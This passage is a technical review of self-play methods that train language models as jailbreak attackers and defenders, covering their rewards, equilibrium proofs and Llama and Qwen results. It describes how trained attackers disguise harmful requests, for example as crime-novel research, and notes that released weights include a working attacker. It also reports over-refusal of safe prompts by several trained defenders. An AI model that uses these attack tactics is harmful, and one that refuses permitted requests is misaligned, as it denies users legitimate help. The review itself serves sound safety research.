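$$A_{P,t}=R_P-\beta\sum_{i=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid y_{<i})},$$

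where $R_P$ is the role's total reward, $T$ is the last token, and $y_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. The sum is the familiar penalty for drifting from the reference model, counted from the current token onwards. The algorithm then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, and it does this separately for each role.

Using a separate mean reward for each role matters because the two roles tend to receive different rewards. If the defender refused every harmful prompt in a batch, for example, each defender would receive 3 and each attacker 0. With a shared mean of 1.5, training would reinforce everything the defender wrote and suppress everything the attacker wrote, even though no attack was better than the others. With separate means, all the advantages would be zero apart from the drift penalty. Liu and colleagues found this step critical for training one model on opposing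 rewards.

Reinforcement learning alone made the models worse at ordinary conversation. To counter this, Liu and colleagues added 30,000 supervised examples, half using harmless prompts from WildJailbreak and half using prompts from HelpSteer3, a public collection of general requests. The original model answered each prompt and then wrote reasoning that could have led to its answer. A filter removed the few examples with harmful content or mistaken refusals. Each update combined the supervised loss with the game's loss, so the model kept training on its original style of answering while it learned to attack and defend.

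### The safety theorem

Liu and colleagues justify self-play with a theorem about a simplified game. A judge scores the defender's answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ with a reward $r(x,y)$, which is −1 if the answer is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe. The defender tries to raise the average reward $V(\pi_A,\pi_D)$, and the attacker tries to lower it. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. By the theorem, a defender at equilibrium answers every possible prompt safely, including prompts that the attacker never sends.

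The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt $x_0$. An attacker could send $x_0$ every time and hold the defender to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well as that, so

$$V(\pi_A^*,\pi_D^*)\le -1.$$

A defender can earn at least 0 against any attacker by refusing every prompt. If it earned less than 0, it could do better by switching to that strategy, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

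The argument is valid, but "safe" means safe according to the judge. If WildGuard fails to flag a kind of harmful answer, the equilibrium defender may still give it. The proof also requires that the judge never score a refusal as unsafe, because the defender must always have a response the judge scores as safe.

With the reward used in training, the proof also requires $r_{\text{harm}}$ to be larger than $r_{\text{refusal}}$ if it is to cover well-disguised prompts labelled "harmless". On these prompts, a harmful answer earns $r_{\text{refusal}}-r_{\text{harm}}$ and a refusal earns $r_{\text{harm}}-r_{\text{refusal}}$. If $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ are equal, both rewards are zero and the contradiction disappears.

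Sampling also weakens the guarantee. The proof assumes the defender gives one fixed answer to each prompt, but a chat model usually samples its answers. The same reasoning then shows only that the average reward for each prompt is at least zero. A defender that gave an unsafe answer 40% of the time and a perfect one 60% of the time would average 0.2. At equilibrium, it could behave this way on prompts the attacker never sends.

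Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. They treat the format and revision rewards as soft limits on what each side may do, so the guarantee covers only attackers within those limits. In support, they note that the defender's answers were harmless nearly 100% of the time late in training, but those answers were to prompts from the training game. On the WildJailbreak test, WildGuard itself still flagged 21.4% of the trained Llama model's answers as harmful, so the model was far from safe against every prompt.

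Even an equilibrium might not be useful. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) points out that a defender that always refuses can also be at equilibrium. If the attacker sends only prompts on which no answer can earn a reward above zero, the defender gains nothing by answering, and the attacker can't push a refusing defender's reward below zero. An ideal defender, which helps wherever it safely can, also gets zero against this attacker, so the reward can't distinguish the two. This is a problem for the theorem more than for Self-RedTeam as trained, where a steady supply of harmless prompts means that constant refusal lowers the defender's reward.

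### Results on Llama

Liu and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's chat model and an abliterated copy. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Standard, before | Standard, after | Abliterated, before | Abliterated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, adversarial, ASR | 25.9 | 14.4 | 65.4 | 22.1 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial, ASR | 67.5 | 21.4 | 99.1 | 24.0 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial, ASR | 23.7 | 9.4 | 47.8 | 13.8 |
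| DAN, ASR | 54.0 | 23.9 | 93.7 | 39.6 |
| HarmBench, plain, ASR | 16.3 | 4.4 | 74.7 | 4.8 |
| WildGuardTest, plain, ASR | 6.3 | 0.3 | 55.3 | 1.9 |
| StrongREJECT, handled safely | 97.1 | 95.8 | 12.1 | 91.2 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 98.4 | 93.6 | 99.2 | 80.6 |
| XSTest, safe prompts answered | 92.4 | 94.9 | 98.8 | 92.0 |

The headline reduction of "up to 95%" matches the standard model's result on WildGuardTest requests that contain no jailbreak. On the four adversarial sets, the relative reductions ranged from 44% on HarmBench to 68% on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the seeds. About one in four DAN prompts still worked.

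The standard model became slightly more willing to answer XSTest questions that sound alarming but are safe, and slightly less willing to answer harmless requests written like jailbreaks. This is a good result for a method that trains on refusals. It held up in another set of results in the same paper, where the trained model answered 94.8% of the safe XSTest prompts and 90.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

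The abliterated model tested whether self-play could teach refusal almost from nothing, and self-play largely succeeded. On plain HarmBench requests, the abliterated model ended up about as safe as the standard one. It remained weaker against jailbreaks, especially DAN, and it refused about a fifth of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Meta's original safety training evidently still helped the standard model resist attacks and tell harmless prompts from harmful ones.

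### Why did a second training run refuse more?

Paulus and colleagues trained their own Self-RedTeam version of Llama using the public code. With GPT-4o as the judge, its ASR on HarmBench's adversarial prompts was 14.9%, almost the same as the 14.4% that Liu and colleagues reported. On WildJailbreak it was 11.5%, about half of Liu and colleagues' figure. But the model answered only 75.6% of safe XSTest prompts, compared with 94.9%, and 72.8% of harmless WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 93.6%.

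Differences between the judges account for part of the XSTest gap. Before either training run, Llama scored 92.4% in one paper and 84.4% in the other, which makes up eight of the 19 points. The remaining 11 arose during training, when compliance rose by 2.5 points in the original run and fell by 8.8 in the second.

Bias in the GPT-4o judge against models trained with Self-RedTeam probably doesn't explain the much larger losses on Llama. Both teams tested the same released Qwen2.5-7B model and got similar results. Training raised its XSTest compliance by 1.2 points in one paper and 0.4 in the other, and in both papers its compliance on the harmless WildJailbreak prompts fell by less than two points.

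Missing supervised data is another possible explanation, since Paulus and colleagues do not say whether they used it. When Liu and colleagues left it out, Llama answered 85.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which would explain some of the fall on that test. But it answered 96.7% of the safe XSTest prompts, more than it did with the data. The code version could also matter, but its effect is unknown because Paulus and colleagues do not say which one they used.

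The evidence better supports the starting model as the explanation. The attacker in AdvGame was an abliterated Llama. Self-RedTeam uses one model for both roles, so starting from that Llama would have made the defender abliterated too. Paulus and colleagues don't name the starting model for this run, but its scores on general tests resemble those of the abliterated version. The table gives their scores on MMLU, ARC-C (school science questions), BBH (hard reasoning tasks) and IFBench (following precise instructions).

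| Model | MMLU | ARC-C | BBH | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama | 69.3 | 83.2 | 71.7 | 28.2 |
| Abliterated Llama | 65.5 | 81.8 | 59.8 | 24.0 |
| Second Self-RedTeam run | 64.8 | 81.8 | 60.9 | 22.3 |

Self-play training alone probably did not cause the lower MMLU score. When Liu and colleagues trained the standard Llama this way, its score fell only from 68.0% to 67.6%.

If the second run did start from the abliterated model, the abliterated columns above are the right comparison. In those columns, Liu and colleagues saw compliance fall by 19 points on WildJailbreak and 7 on XSTest. In the second run, compliance fell by 27 and 9 points from the abliterated baseline of Paulus and colleagues. Some difference is normal, since WildJailbreak compliance varied with a standard deviation of about seven points across eight checkpoints of the abliterated model that Liu and colleagues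 trained.

This is an inference from test scores, and Paulus and colleagues explain the fall on WildJailbreak differently. They suggest that Llama is a weaker attacker than Qwen and rarely writes the hardest kind of harmless prompt, so the defender never learns to answer it. Their own method, which used a standard Llama as the defender, also cut compliance on this test to 69.9%. But Liu and colleagues kept it at 93.6% with a standard Llama in both roles, so a Llama attacker doesn't always lead to heavy refusal. The second run confirms that Self-RedTeam can make a Llama model more robust when scored by an outside judge, but it is weak evidence about how often the method makes the standard Llama refuse harmless requests.

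### Safety Self-Play: training on harmful requests only

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, also train one model in both roles, with a method called Safety Self-Play. (They are not the team behind *Lifelong Safety Alignment*.) The attacker turns a harmful request into a jailbreak, the defender answers, and a language model scores the answer from 1 for a refusal or safe redirection to 5 for full compliance. The rewards for a score $S$ are

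$$r^{\text{att}}=\frac{S-1}{4},\qquad r^{\text{def}}=\frac{5-S}{4}.$$

They always add up to 1. A score of 2, for example, gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75.

The method also stores failures and returns to them later. One pool holds requests for which the attacker found no good jailbreak, and the other holds jailbreaks that the defender handled badly. The priority of item $i$ is

$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}},$$

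where $\bar r_i$ is its latest reward, $n_i$ the number of times the model has replayed it, $N$ the size of the pool, and $c$ a constant. The first part favours items on which the model still does badly. The second favours items it has seldom revisited, and for a pool of fixed size it halves after three replays. An item leaves the pool once its reward reaches a threshold. Replay addresses the forgetting that Meta had seen in its own rounds of training, and it gives the defender more practice on attacks that still work.

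The table gives the ASR on Llama 3 8B Instruct, in percent, including versions without replay and without the shared model.

| Attack | Untouched | Full method | No replay | No shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 78.4 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| PAIR | 68.2 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| TAP | 64.5 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| DAN | 82.1 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

The baseline attack success rates are surprisingly high. In a separate comparison of attacks in the same paper, PAIR succeeded on 28.5% of requests to the original Llama model and TAP on 32.0%, less than half the rates in this table. That comparison used only HarmBench, while the defence tests also used AdvBench, which may explain some of the difference. Earlier measurements of PAIR on this model ranged from 9% to 54%, depending on the paper and the judge. If the lower baseline is right, Safety Self-Play cut PAIR's success rate by 26 percentage points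 instead of 66. That would still be a large improvement, and the low rates after training are the more informative figures.

A more serious concern is that all 5,000 training requests are harmful, and a refusal always earns the defender the maximum reward. Nothing in the game discourages the defender from refusing everything, so the always-refuse strategy that La Malfa and colleagues describe is the easiest way to succeed. The trained Llama refused 24.6% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench, a lower rate than with any of the four other defences compared. Wang and colleagues do not report the rate for the model before self-play training, but Chen and colleagues measured about 10% in a different set-up, so self-play may have more than doubled refusals of safe prompts. The model's score on school mathematics also fell, from 84.5% to 75.3%.

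### Does sharing weights weaken the attacks?

Using one set of weights for both roles saves memory, and Liu and colleagues argue that it also lets the model find its own blind spots instead of adapting to an outside attacker. The drawback is that training in one role can affect the other, as it clearly did on Llama. When Liu and colleagues sampled 4,527 rewrite attempts from the second half of training, they found that the attacker had refused 25.3% of them. The rate for their Qwen models was at most 0.11%.

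When the attacker refuses to rewrite a seed, the defender receives a harmless sentence and learns little from it. Since the attacker handles half the seeds, this may have wasted about an eighth of the defender's training prompts. In one run, the attacker had begun refusing by step 200, but a checkpoint from another run with the same order of prompts completed every rewrite in the comparison.

Liu and colleagues attribute the attacker's refusals to the standard Llama's existing tendency to refuse, and the abliterated version's lower refusal rate of 7.2% supports this explanation. But the abliterated model began with almost no refusals, so it probably learned to refuse as a defender and then did the same as an attacker. Although it refused less often as an attacker, it ended up less robust than the standard model. The standard model's greater initial safety seems to have mattered more than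 the attacks it refused to write.

La Malfa and colleagues describe the interaction mathematically. Let $J_D$ and $J_A$ be the average rewards of the defender and the attacker, and let $\theta$ be the shared weights. A training step of size $\eta$ that improves the defender changes the attacker's reward by approximately

$$\eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta J_A,\ \nabla_\theta J_D\big\rangle.$$

The brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and negative when they oppose each other. If it is negative, a step that strengthens the defence also undoes some of what the attacker has learned. The sign and size of the inner product have to be measured for each model. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that training can settle into a state where the attacks are too weak to challenge the defences. Their solution is to freeze the original weights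 and train a small add-on, a LoRA adapter, for each role. They tested it only on Qwen2.5 models, so its effect on the Llama attacker's refusals is unknown.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the shared model was slightly more robust than the version without sharing against every attack in the table above, though the differences were only a few points and could partly reflect chance. Their trained attacker also remained effective despite sharing weights with the defender. It succeeded on 52.5% of HarmBench requests to an unmodified Llama 3 8B, compared with 28.5% for PAIR.

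But an effective attacker creates a different problem, because anyone who downloads a self-play model also gets the attacker. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a system prompt that blocks the attacker's instructions, screening the output with a classifier, and restricting access to the weights. The first two protect a hosted service, but someone who runs their own copy of the model can remove them.

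*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the conflict by using separate weights for each role. It starts an attacker, a defender and an evaluator from the same Qwen3 model, then updates the three copies in turn with GRPO. The defender receives −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and 1 for safe, useful guidance. The evaluator learns to sort answers into these three types from the majority vote of several other models. Tan and colleagues expect that training one model to attack would weaken its safety, but leave open whether a single model could fill all three roles.

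Tan and colleagues did not train a Llama defender, but they used Llama models as targets. Their largest attacker raised its success rate from 60% to 90% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, a reasoning model that Nvidia built from Llama. Against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an attacker from an earlier stage of training succeeded 6.6% of the time. When they trained the attacker alone, without updating the other two models or penalising repetition, it settled on a few fixed templates. Its success rate rose to 98.2% against the Nvidia model but fell to 0.2% against Meta's. Liu and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender: 86% of its attacks used the same tactic, compared with 30% for the most common tactic in self-play. A defender that keeps changing seems to keep the attacks varied, whether or not the attacker and defender share weights.

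## What happens when attacker and defender are separate models?

When attacker and defender have separate weights, a training step that strengthens one can't undo what the other has learned. Two such methods, AdvGame and MAGIC, made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct much more robust to fixed sets of jailbreaks, but they left different weaknesses. DAN prompts still succeeded 42.0% of the time after AdvGame, compared with 1.7% to 5.0% after MAGIC. WildJailbreak prompts succeeded 6.4% of the time after AdvGame and 14.7% to 28.1% after MAGIC.

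### Getting a safety-trained model to attack

Paulus and colleagues argue that training the same weights for both attack and defence pushes them in opposite directions, which can weaken the attacks or lead the attacker to refuse. Wen and colleagues call this a gradient conflict. Liu and colleagues counted refusals in their shared Llama model that are consistent with this argument, but neither AdvGame nor MAGIC isolates the effect of sharing weights. The closest comparison, between Self-RedTeam and a variant of AdvGame, also changed the rewards and the learning algorithm. But in Safety Self-Play, the shared model was slightly more robust than the version without sharing.

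Even when the attacker has its own weights, a standard Llama model refuses to write attacks before any training begins. AdvGame used an abliterated attacker, while Wen and colleagues kept the standard model and taught it to attack with supervised fine-tuning, which they call a warm-up. Their harmful examples came from SorryBench, a public set of 440 requests, each disguised in 20 ways, including role play, misspelling and translation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote reasoning that could lead from each plain request to its disguised version. For the harmless examples, another model rewrote 20,000 innocent prompts to look like jailbreaks.

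An abliterated model, which no longer refuses requests, is not necessarily a good attacker. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave several untrained attackers one try per HarmBench request against OpenAI's GPT-4.1. An abliterated Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 14.0% of requests and a standard Qwen2.5-7B on 29.0%. Reinforcement learning raised the Qwen model's success rate to 69.5%. An abliterated attacker therefore still has to learn to attack during the game, while MAGIC's attacker starts with a range of techniques.

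### What AdvGame rewards

Each step of AdvGame starts from a plain seed, which may be harmful or harmless. The attacker writes two versions of it, and a judge discards any version that isn't faithful to the seed's intent. The defender then writes two answers to each remaining version without seeing the seed, and the judge picks the better answer in each pair.

The better answer is the more helpful one for a harmless seed and the better deflection for a harmful seed. A deflection engages with the user but offers safe, related information. The judge is instructed to score both answers side by side from 0 to 10, and the higher score wins. Under these instructions, a plain refusal should score 3 to 5 and an excellent deflection 8 to 10, so the defender learns to prefer deflection to refusal.

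Self-RedTeam gives the attacker the opposite of the defender's game reward, but Paulus and colleagues argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy. If a strange prompt makes the defender produce gibberish, the defender fails and the attacker wins without obtaining anything harmful. AdvGame instead swaps the defender's two goals, rewarding the attacker for a compliant answer to a harmful seed and a deflection of a harmless one. The table shows the difference for a harmful seed.

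| Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward if simply opposite | Attacker's reward in AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative deflection | High | Low | Low |
| Gibberish | Low | High | Low |
| Harmful compliance | Low | High | High |

The judge compares answers with the seed rather than the attacker's rewording, so the attacker gains little from a prompt that draws a long answer to some other question. The judge chooses between the attacker's two versions by comparing only the defender's better answer to each. If only one version is faithful to the seed, it wins automatically. Using the better answer makes the attacker practise against a slightly stronger opponent than the current defender, which produced a slightly better final defender in tests on Qwen.

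### Preference losses and averaged weights

These choices give each model pairs of winning and losing outputs. The defender trains on its answers with the DPO loss, and the attacker trains on its prompts with the same loss, using its own frozen starting version as the reference model. A second version of AdvGame replaces the DPO loss with the squared loss from IPO. On Llama, the two versions had similar attack success rates on the fixed sets of adversarial prompts.

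The penalty for drifting from the starting model gives the game a single equilibrium, which has the exponential form that Rafailov and colleagues derived for RLHF. If the judge prefers a deflection to a harmful answer 73% of the time, the implied reward gap is 1, and with $\beta=0.1$ the equilibrium multiplies the odds in favour of the deflection by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The harmful answer becomes rare but never impossible, so the equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety. The equilibrium also assumes that the defender knows the seed and whether it is harmful, but the real defender has to infer both from the attacker's prompt.

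AdvGame doesn't sample prompts and answers from the newest weights. It uses a running average for each model,

$$\pi^{\gamma}_{t+1}=(1-\gamma)\,\pi^{\gamma}_t+\gamma\,\pi_\theta,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ stands for the newest weights. DPO can learn from a pair of answers whichever model wrote them, so the slight mismatch does no harm, and the average smooths out sudden changes. Paulus and colleagues also take the averaged weights, not the newest ones, as the final models.

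Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.95 and call it the decay rate. That usually means the old average makes up 95% of the new one at each step, so the average reflects roughly the last 20 updates. Their printed formula instead gives 95% to the newest weights, which would do almost no smoothing. The usual meaning fits the results better, because averaging made a large difference. When they sampled from the newest weights instead of the average in a Qwen experiment, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% to 19.9% on HarmBench and from 8.5% to 49.5% on WildJailbreak.

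### MAGIC: alternating updates and a stricter equilibrium

MAGIC returns to alternation, but with much shorter turns than the rounds of attack and retraining described earlier. The defender trains for 15 steps against a fixed attacker, then the attacker trains for 15 steps against the fixed defender. Wen and colleagues stopped after 200 steps. Both models learn through GRPO, with four samples per prompt. The seeds are 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless plain prompts from WildJailbreak.

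The defender gains 1 point for a safe answer and loses 1 for a harmful one. It gains another 0.5 for refusing when the seed is harmful or answering when it is harmless, and loses 0.5 for the opposite. The attacker receives the negative of this total, plus 0.5 if it keeps its reasoning separate from its prompt. Assuming that it does, the possible rewards are these:

| Seed | Defender's answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
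|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Harmful | Safe answer, no refusal | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1.5 | 2.0 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The refusal score depends on the seed prompt, not the rewritten one, so a well-disguised jailbreak still counts as harmful, whereas in Self-RedTeam it may not.

But the reward does not depend on whether the attacker's prompt stays faithful to the seed, so the attacker can score higher by ignoring its instruction to stay on topic. If it turns a harmless seed into a harmful request, a defender that correctly refuses gets 0.5 instead of 1.5, and the attacker gets 0 instead of −1. If the defender gives a harmful answer, the attacker gets 1. Either way, the defender learns something slightly wrong about which prompts it should refuse.

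Wen and colleagues base MAGIC on a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender gives the best possible response to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. For any prompt, let $M$ be the highest reward an answer can earn. A refusal earns at least 0, so $M\ge 0$. If the defender sometimes gave an answer worth less than $M$, its average reward would be below $M$, so it would not be responding as well as possible. Every answer must therefore earn $M$, which makes every answer safe by the judge's standard. This result closes the gap that sampling leaves in Liu and colleagues' theorem.

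Two of MAGIC's settings fit this argument. A refusal always earns at least 0.5, even when the seed is harmless, and Wen and colleagues use no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so nothing in the objective keeps harmful answers possible. However, the stronger conclusion assumes that the defender gives a best response even to prompts the attacker doesn't write. Training only improves the defender on prompts the attacker writes, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a best response to the others. The trained Llama model still fell well short of that standard on WildJailbreak.

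### Results on Llama

Wen and colleagues report different results for the trained Llama model in their main comparison and in their ablation study, which compares MAGIC with simplified versions of itself. They don't explain the difference, but the untouched model's scores are identical in both, so the trained model's results probably come from different training runs or checkpoints. All figures are percentages.

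| Test | AdvGame, before | AdvGame, after | MAGIC, before | MAGIC, main comparison | MAGIC, ablation study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, adversarial, ASR | 25.0 | 7.4 | 21.3 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| WildJailbreak, adversarial, ASR | 58.6 | 6.4 | 65.9 | 14.7 | 28.1 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial, ASR | 29.7 | 2.1 | 18.7 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| DAN, ASR | 49.3 | 42.0 | 51.7 | 5.0 | 1.7 |
| HarmBench, plain, ASR | 15.3 | 3.1 | 9.4 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
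| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 98.8 | 69.9 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 95.6 |

AdvGame cut the attack success rate by 70% on HarmBench, 89% on WildJailbreak and 93% on WildGuardTest. On DAN, successful attacks fell only from 148 to 126 out of 300 prompts, and chance could explain much of that drop. MAGIC made large gains on all four adversarial sets, but the WildJailbreak results for its two versions differ by more than 13 percentage points, or about 270 of 2,000 prompts, which is more than many of the gaps between methods.

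The judges also differ, with GPT-4o scoring AdvGame's tests and WildGuard scoring MAGIC's. GPT-4o was much stricter than WildGuard on MAGIC's Llama model when the requests were plain, so MAGIC's lowest figures may be partly due to WildGuard's leniency.

### Why are they strong on different tests?

On WildJailbreak, much of the difference seems to come from the attacker's starting point. Wen and colleagues also ran MAGIC with an abliterated Llama as the attacker and no warm-up, much as in AdvGame. Compared with the run that used a warmed-up attacker, the attack success rate fell from 28.1% to 4.1%, close to AdvGame's 6.4%. The share of harmless prompts the model answered also fell, from 95.6% to 84.0%. Warming up the attacker thus produced a defender more willing to answer anything written like a jailbreak, harmful or harmless.

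This supports Paulus and colleagues' explanation for their own model's refusals, which is that a Llama attacker rarely writes the most difficult harmless prompts. MAGIC's attacker was trained on 20,000 examples of such prompts before the game began. A defender that is never trained on harmless prompts that closely resemble jailbreaks can do well by treating the style of a jailbreak as a sign of harm. It then scores well on WildJailbreak's harmful prompts partly because it refuses prompts written in that style, including harmless ones.

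The gap on DAN is harder to explain. The judges are unlikely to account for it, because the untouched model's scores were within three points of each other. GPT-4o also doesn't score DAN as effective against every defence. When Paulus and colleagues used it as the judge, DAN succeeded 1% of the time against a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breakers and 0% of the time against one trained with latent adversarial training.

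AdvGame's preference for deflection is a more likely cause. A model that has learned to engage with harmful requests might stay in the role that a DAN prompt assigns, whereas refusing would end the role-play. But the same game cut DAN's success rate to 10.3% on Qwen, and a GRPO variant of AdvGame cut it to 0.3% on Llama. Rewarding refusal doesn't fully solve the problem, since Self-RedTeam rewards it and DAN still succeeded 23.9% of the time.

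MAGIC's advantage on DAN also doesn't depend on its attacker. When Wen and colleagues trained Llama on plain requests with no attacker, DAN succeeded only 1.3% of the time. One remaining difference is that MAGIC has no drift penalty, so its defender can move further from the original model's tendency to go along with role play. Neither team has tested whether this explains the advantage.

### Is GRPO too unstable for co-training?

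Paulus and colleagues chose preference losses partly because GRPO worked poorly in their game. In the GRPO version, the judge scored each answer separately instead of comparing two. On Qwen2.5-7B, rewards fluctuated sharply and the defender's performance declined later in training. The final attack success rate on HarmBench was 14.9%, compared with 4.7% for the DPO version. Sampling from averaged weights, which had greatly helped DPO, raised the GRPO version's rate to 33.6%.

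On Llama, the GRPO version failed in a different way. It had the lowest attack success rates of any version of AdvGame, at 1.7% on HarmBench and 1.5% on WildJailbreak, but largely because it had become less useful. It answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, and its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 29.9 to 18.3. Paulus and colleagues published training curves only for Qwen, so it isn't clear whether the Llama run was unstable or the model steadily came to refuse too much.

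Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, got GRPO to train both sides without such trouble. Their method, AdvGRPO, has three main features:

- The attacker first trains alone against a fixed model, so that it can challenge the defender from the start.
- The two models then take turns, with ten steps each.
- A technique called GDPO rescales each kind of reward to the same spread before adding them together. If scores for attack success range from 0 to 1 and scores for prompt quality only from 0.4 to 0.5, a simple sum would mostly reflect attack success.

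Bullwinkel and colleagues used only Qwen2.5-7B models as defenders. With a 14B attacker, the attack success rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench and from 85.9% to 21.2% on WildJailbreak. The defender still answered 88.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts. They compare these results with AdvGame's published scores, but the two papers used different judges. The original Qwen model's attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 85.9% in their paper and 69.6% in AdvGame's, so the comparison doesn't show which method works better.

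The researchers removed each feature in turn and trained every variant three times. The defender stayed helpful on harmless prompts in all 12 runs, but its safety varied more. The average WildJailbreak rate was 21.8% for the full method, 30.4% without GDPO and 32.1% without the attacker's early training. The standard deviations between runs without those features were 15 and 17 points respectively, so three runs are too few to establish how much either one helps. Switching sides after every step instead of every ten gave 22.9%, which suggests that the length of each turn matters little.

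AdvGRPO remained stable when any one of its features was removed, so no single feature can explain its stability. The harmless half of the training data is a more promising explanation. AdvGRPO's defender receives ordinary harmless prompts straight from a dataset, which gives it a steady source of reward for being helpful, whereas AdvGame's attacker rewrites these prompts to provoke a refusal. AdvGRPO also trains only small LoRA adapters, which limits how far the model can change.

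MAGIC provides the more relevant evidence for Llama. It used GRPO to train both the attacker and the defender, and its attacker rewrote harmless prompts. The defender still answered about 96% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. GRPO can therefore co-train Llama models without causing heavy refusal, at least over 200 steps. AdvGame's runs could last up to 1,000 steps, so MAGIC's shorter runs may have ended before similar problems appeared. Paulus and colleagues say better settings and rewards might improve their GRPO results.

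Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that GRPO kept reinforcing whatever already worked, so their attacker came to present nearly every request as research for a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for less predictable wording made the attacks slightly more varied but lowered their success rate by about ten points. A second technique changed almost nothing. The researchers suggest that these narrow attacks may explain why DAN still succeeded about 24% of the time against their defender. MAGIC's results cast doubt on that explanation, since DAN succeeded 4.3% of the time against its Qwen defender even when that defender trained with no attacker.

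### CHASE: training Llama against a larger attacker

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, used GRPO in a different arrangement. Their defender was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their attacker was Hermes-4-14B, a larger model from Nous Research. The attacker received no examples of jailbreaks and had to discover its own. Its reward was

$$R=(1-r)\,\frac{s+c}{2}\times I,$$

where $r$ is 1 if the defender refuses and 0 otherwise, $s$ and $c$ measure how specific and convincing the answer is, and $I$ measures how well it fulfils the original request. All but $r$ range from 0 to 1. Multiplication prevents a shortcut. A detailed answer to a different, harmless question might have $s=c=0.9$ and $I=0$. It would earn nothing here, but 0.45 if the reward were the average of the two parts.

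The defender trained on about 800 plain harmful requests and 800 successful rewrites. GRPO alone was not enough because Llama's sampled answers to a given prompt usually all got the same score, which left GRPO nothing to learn from. It tended to refuse plain requests every time and comply with rewrites every time. After GRPO, the model refused 48% of the rewrites, up from none. Markasserithodi and colleagues then sampled many more answers, kept the best refusals and fine-tuned the model on them together with ordinary helpful answers. For requests the model never refused, another model supplied the refusal.

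The defender faced five attacks that were not used in its training, and its answers were scored with StrongREJECT, where 0 is safest and 1 is most harmful. The average score fell from 0.479 to 0.272 after one round and to 0.115 after three. In the first round, the score for AutoDAN fell by 51% and 75% on the two sets of requests, while the score for PAIR, which adapts to each refusal, fell by only 28% and 20%. Translation into less common languages became more effective on one set, JailbreakBench, though its score stayed low. One appendix also lists JailbreakBench as a source of the attacker's training prompts, so some of the test requests may not have been new.

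When Markasserithodi and colleagues trained the defender on rewrites from PAIR instead of CHASE's own, the score for PAIR fell by 72% to 87%, but the average over all five attacks fell by only 29%, compared with 43% with CHASE's rewrites. Training on CHASE's learned attacks seems to have given the defender resistance that extends beyond a single method.

CHASE also retrained its attacker in each round. The share of attempts that got past a refusal rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds, while the attacker's average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The defender refused less often, but its answers were less specific or convincing. A test that counted only refusals would have shown the defence getting worse.

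The gains came with heavy over-refusal. After one round, the model refused none of 100 ordinary harmless prompts but answered only 44.4% of the safe prompts in XSTest, and only 8% of those set in games or stories. Its MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10. Markasserithodi and colleagues report neither test for the later rounds, so the loss of helpfulness that came with the larger safety gain is unknown. They defend the refusals by arguing that many jailbreaks use fiction and role play. Yet hand-written jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, which rely on role-play characters, succeeded 27.8% of the time.

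## Do the gains hold against attacks the model was not trained on?

The gains hold best against attacks that resemble the ones in training. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AdvGame cut the success rates of PAIR and TAP, which reword requests in ordinary language, by 79% and 74%. It cut GCG's success rate by 43% and DAN's by only 15%. In multi-turn tests of Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, which used Qwen models, most of the gains were small. These gaps may arise because attackers trained with reinforcement learning tend to settle on a few ways to disguise a request, which gives the defender little practice against others.

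### Four ways an attack can be new

An attack may concern a topic missing from the training data, such as weapons when the training requests were all about fraud. It may use new wording for a familiar topic and disguise, or a method of disguise that was not in the training data. The attacker may also adapt the attack to the trained model, using the model's answers or weights.

| What is new | Tests on Llama |
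|---|---|
| Topic | Egida's held-out topics; the harmful requests in the LPA tests |
| Wording | WildJailbreak's adversarial prompts; held-out prompts from Rainbow Teaming's attacker |
| Method | DAN; HarmBench's fixed attacks; Egida's held-out styles |
| Adaptation to the defender | PAIR, TAP, GCG and AutoDAN, run against the trained model |

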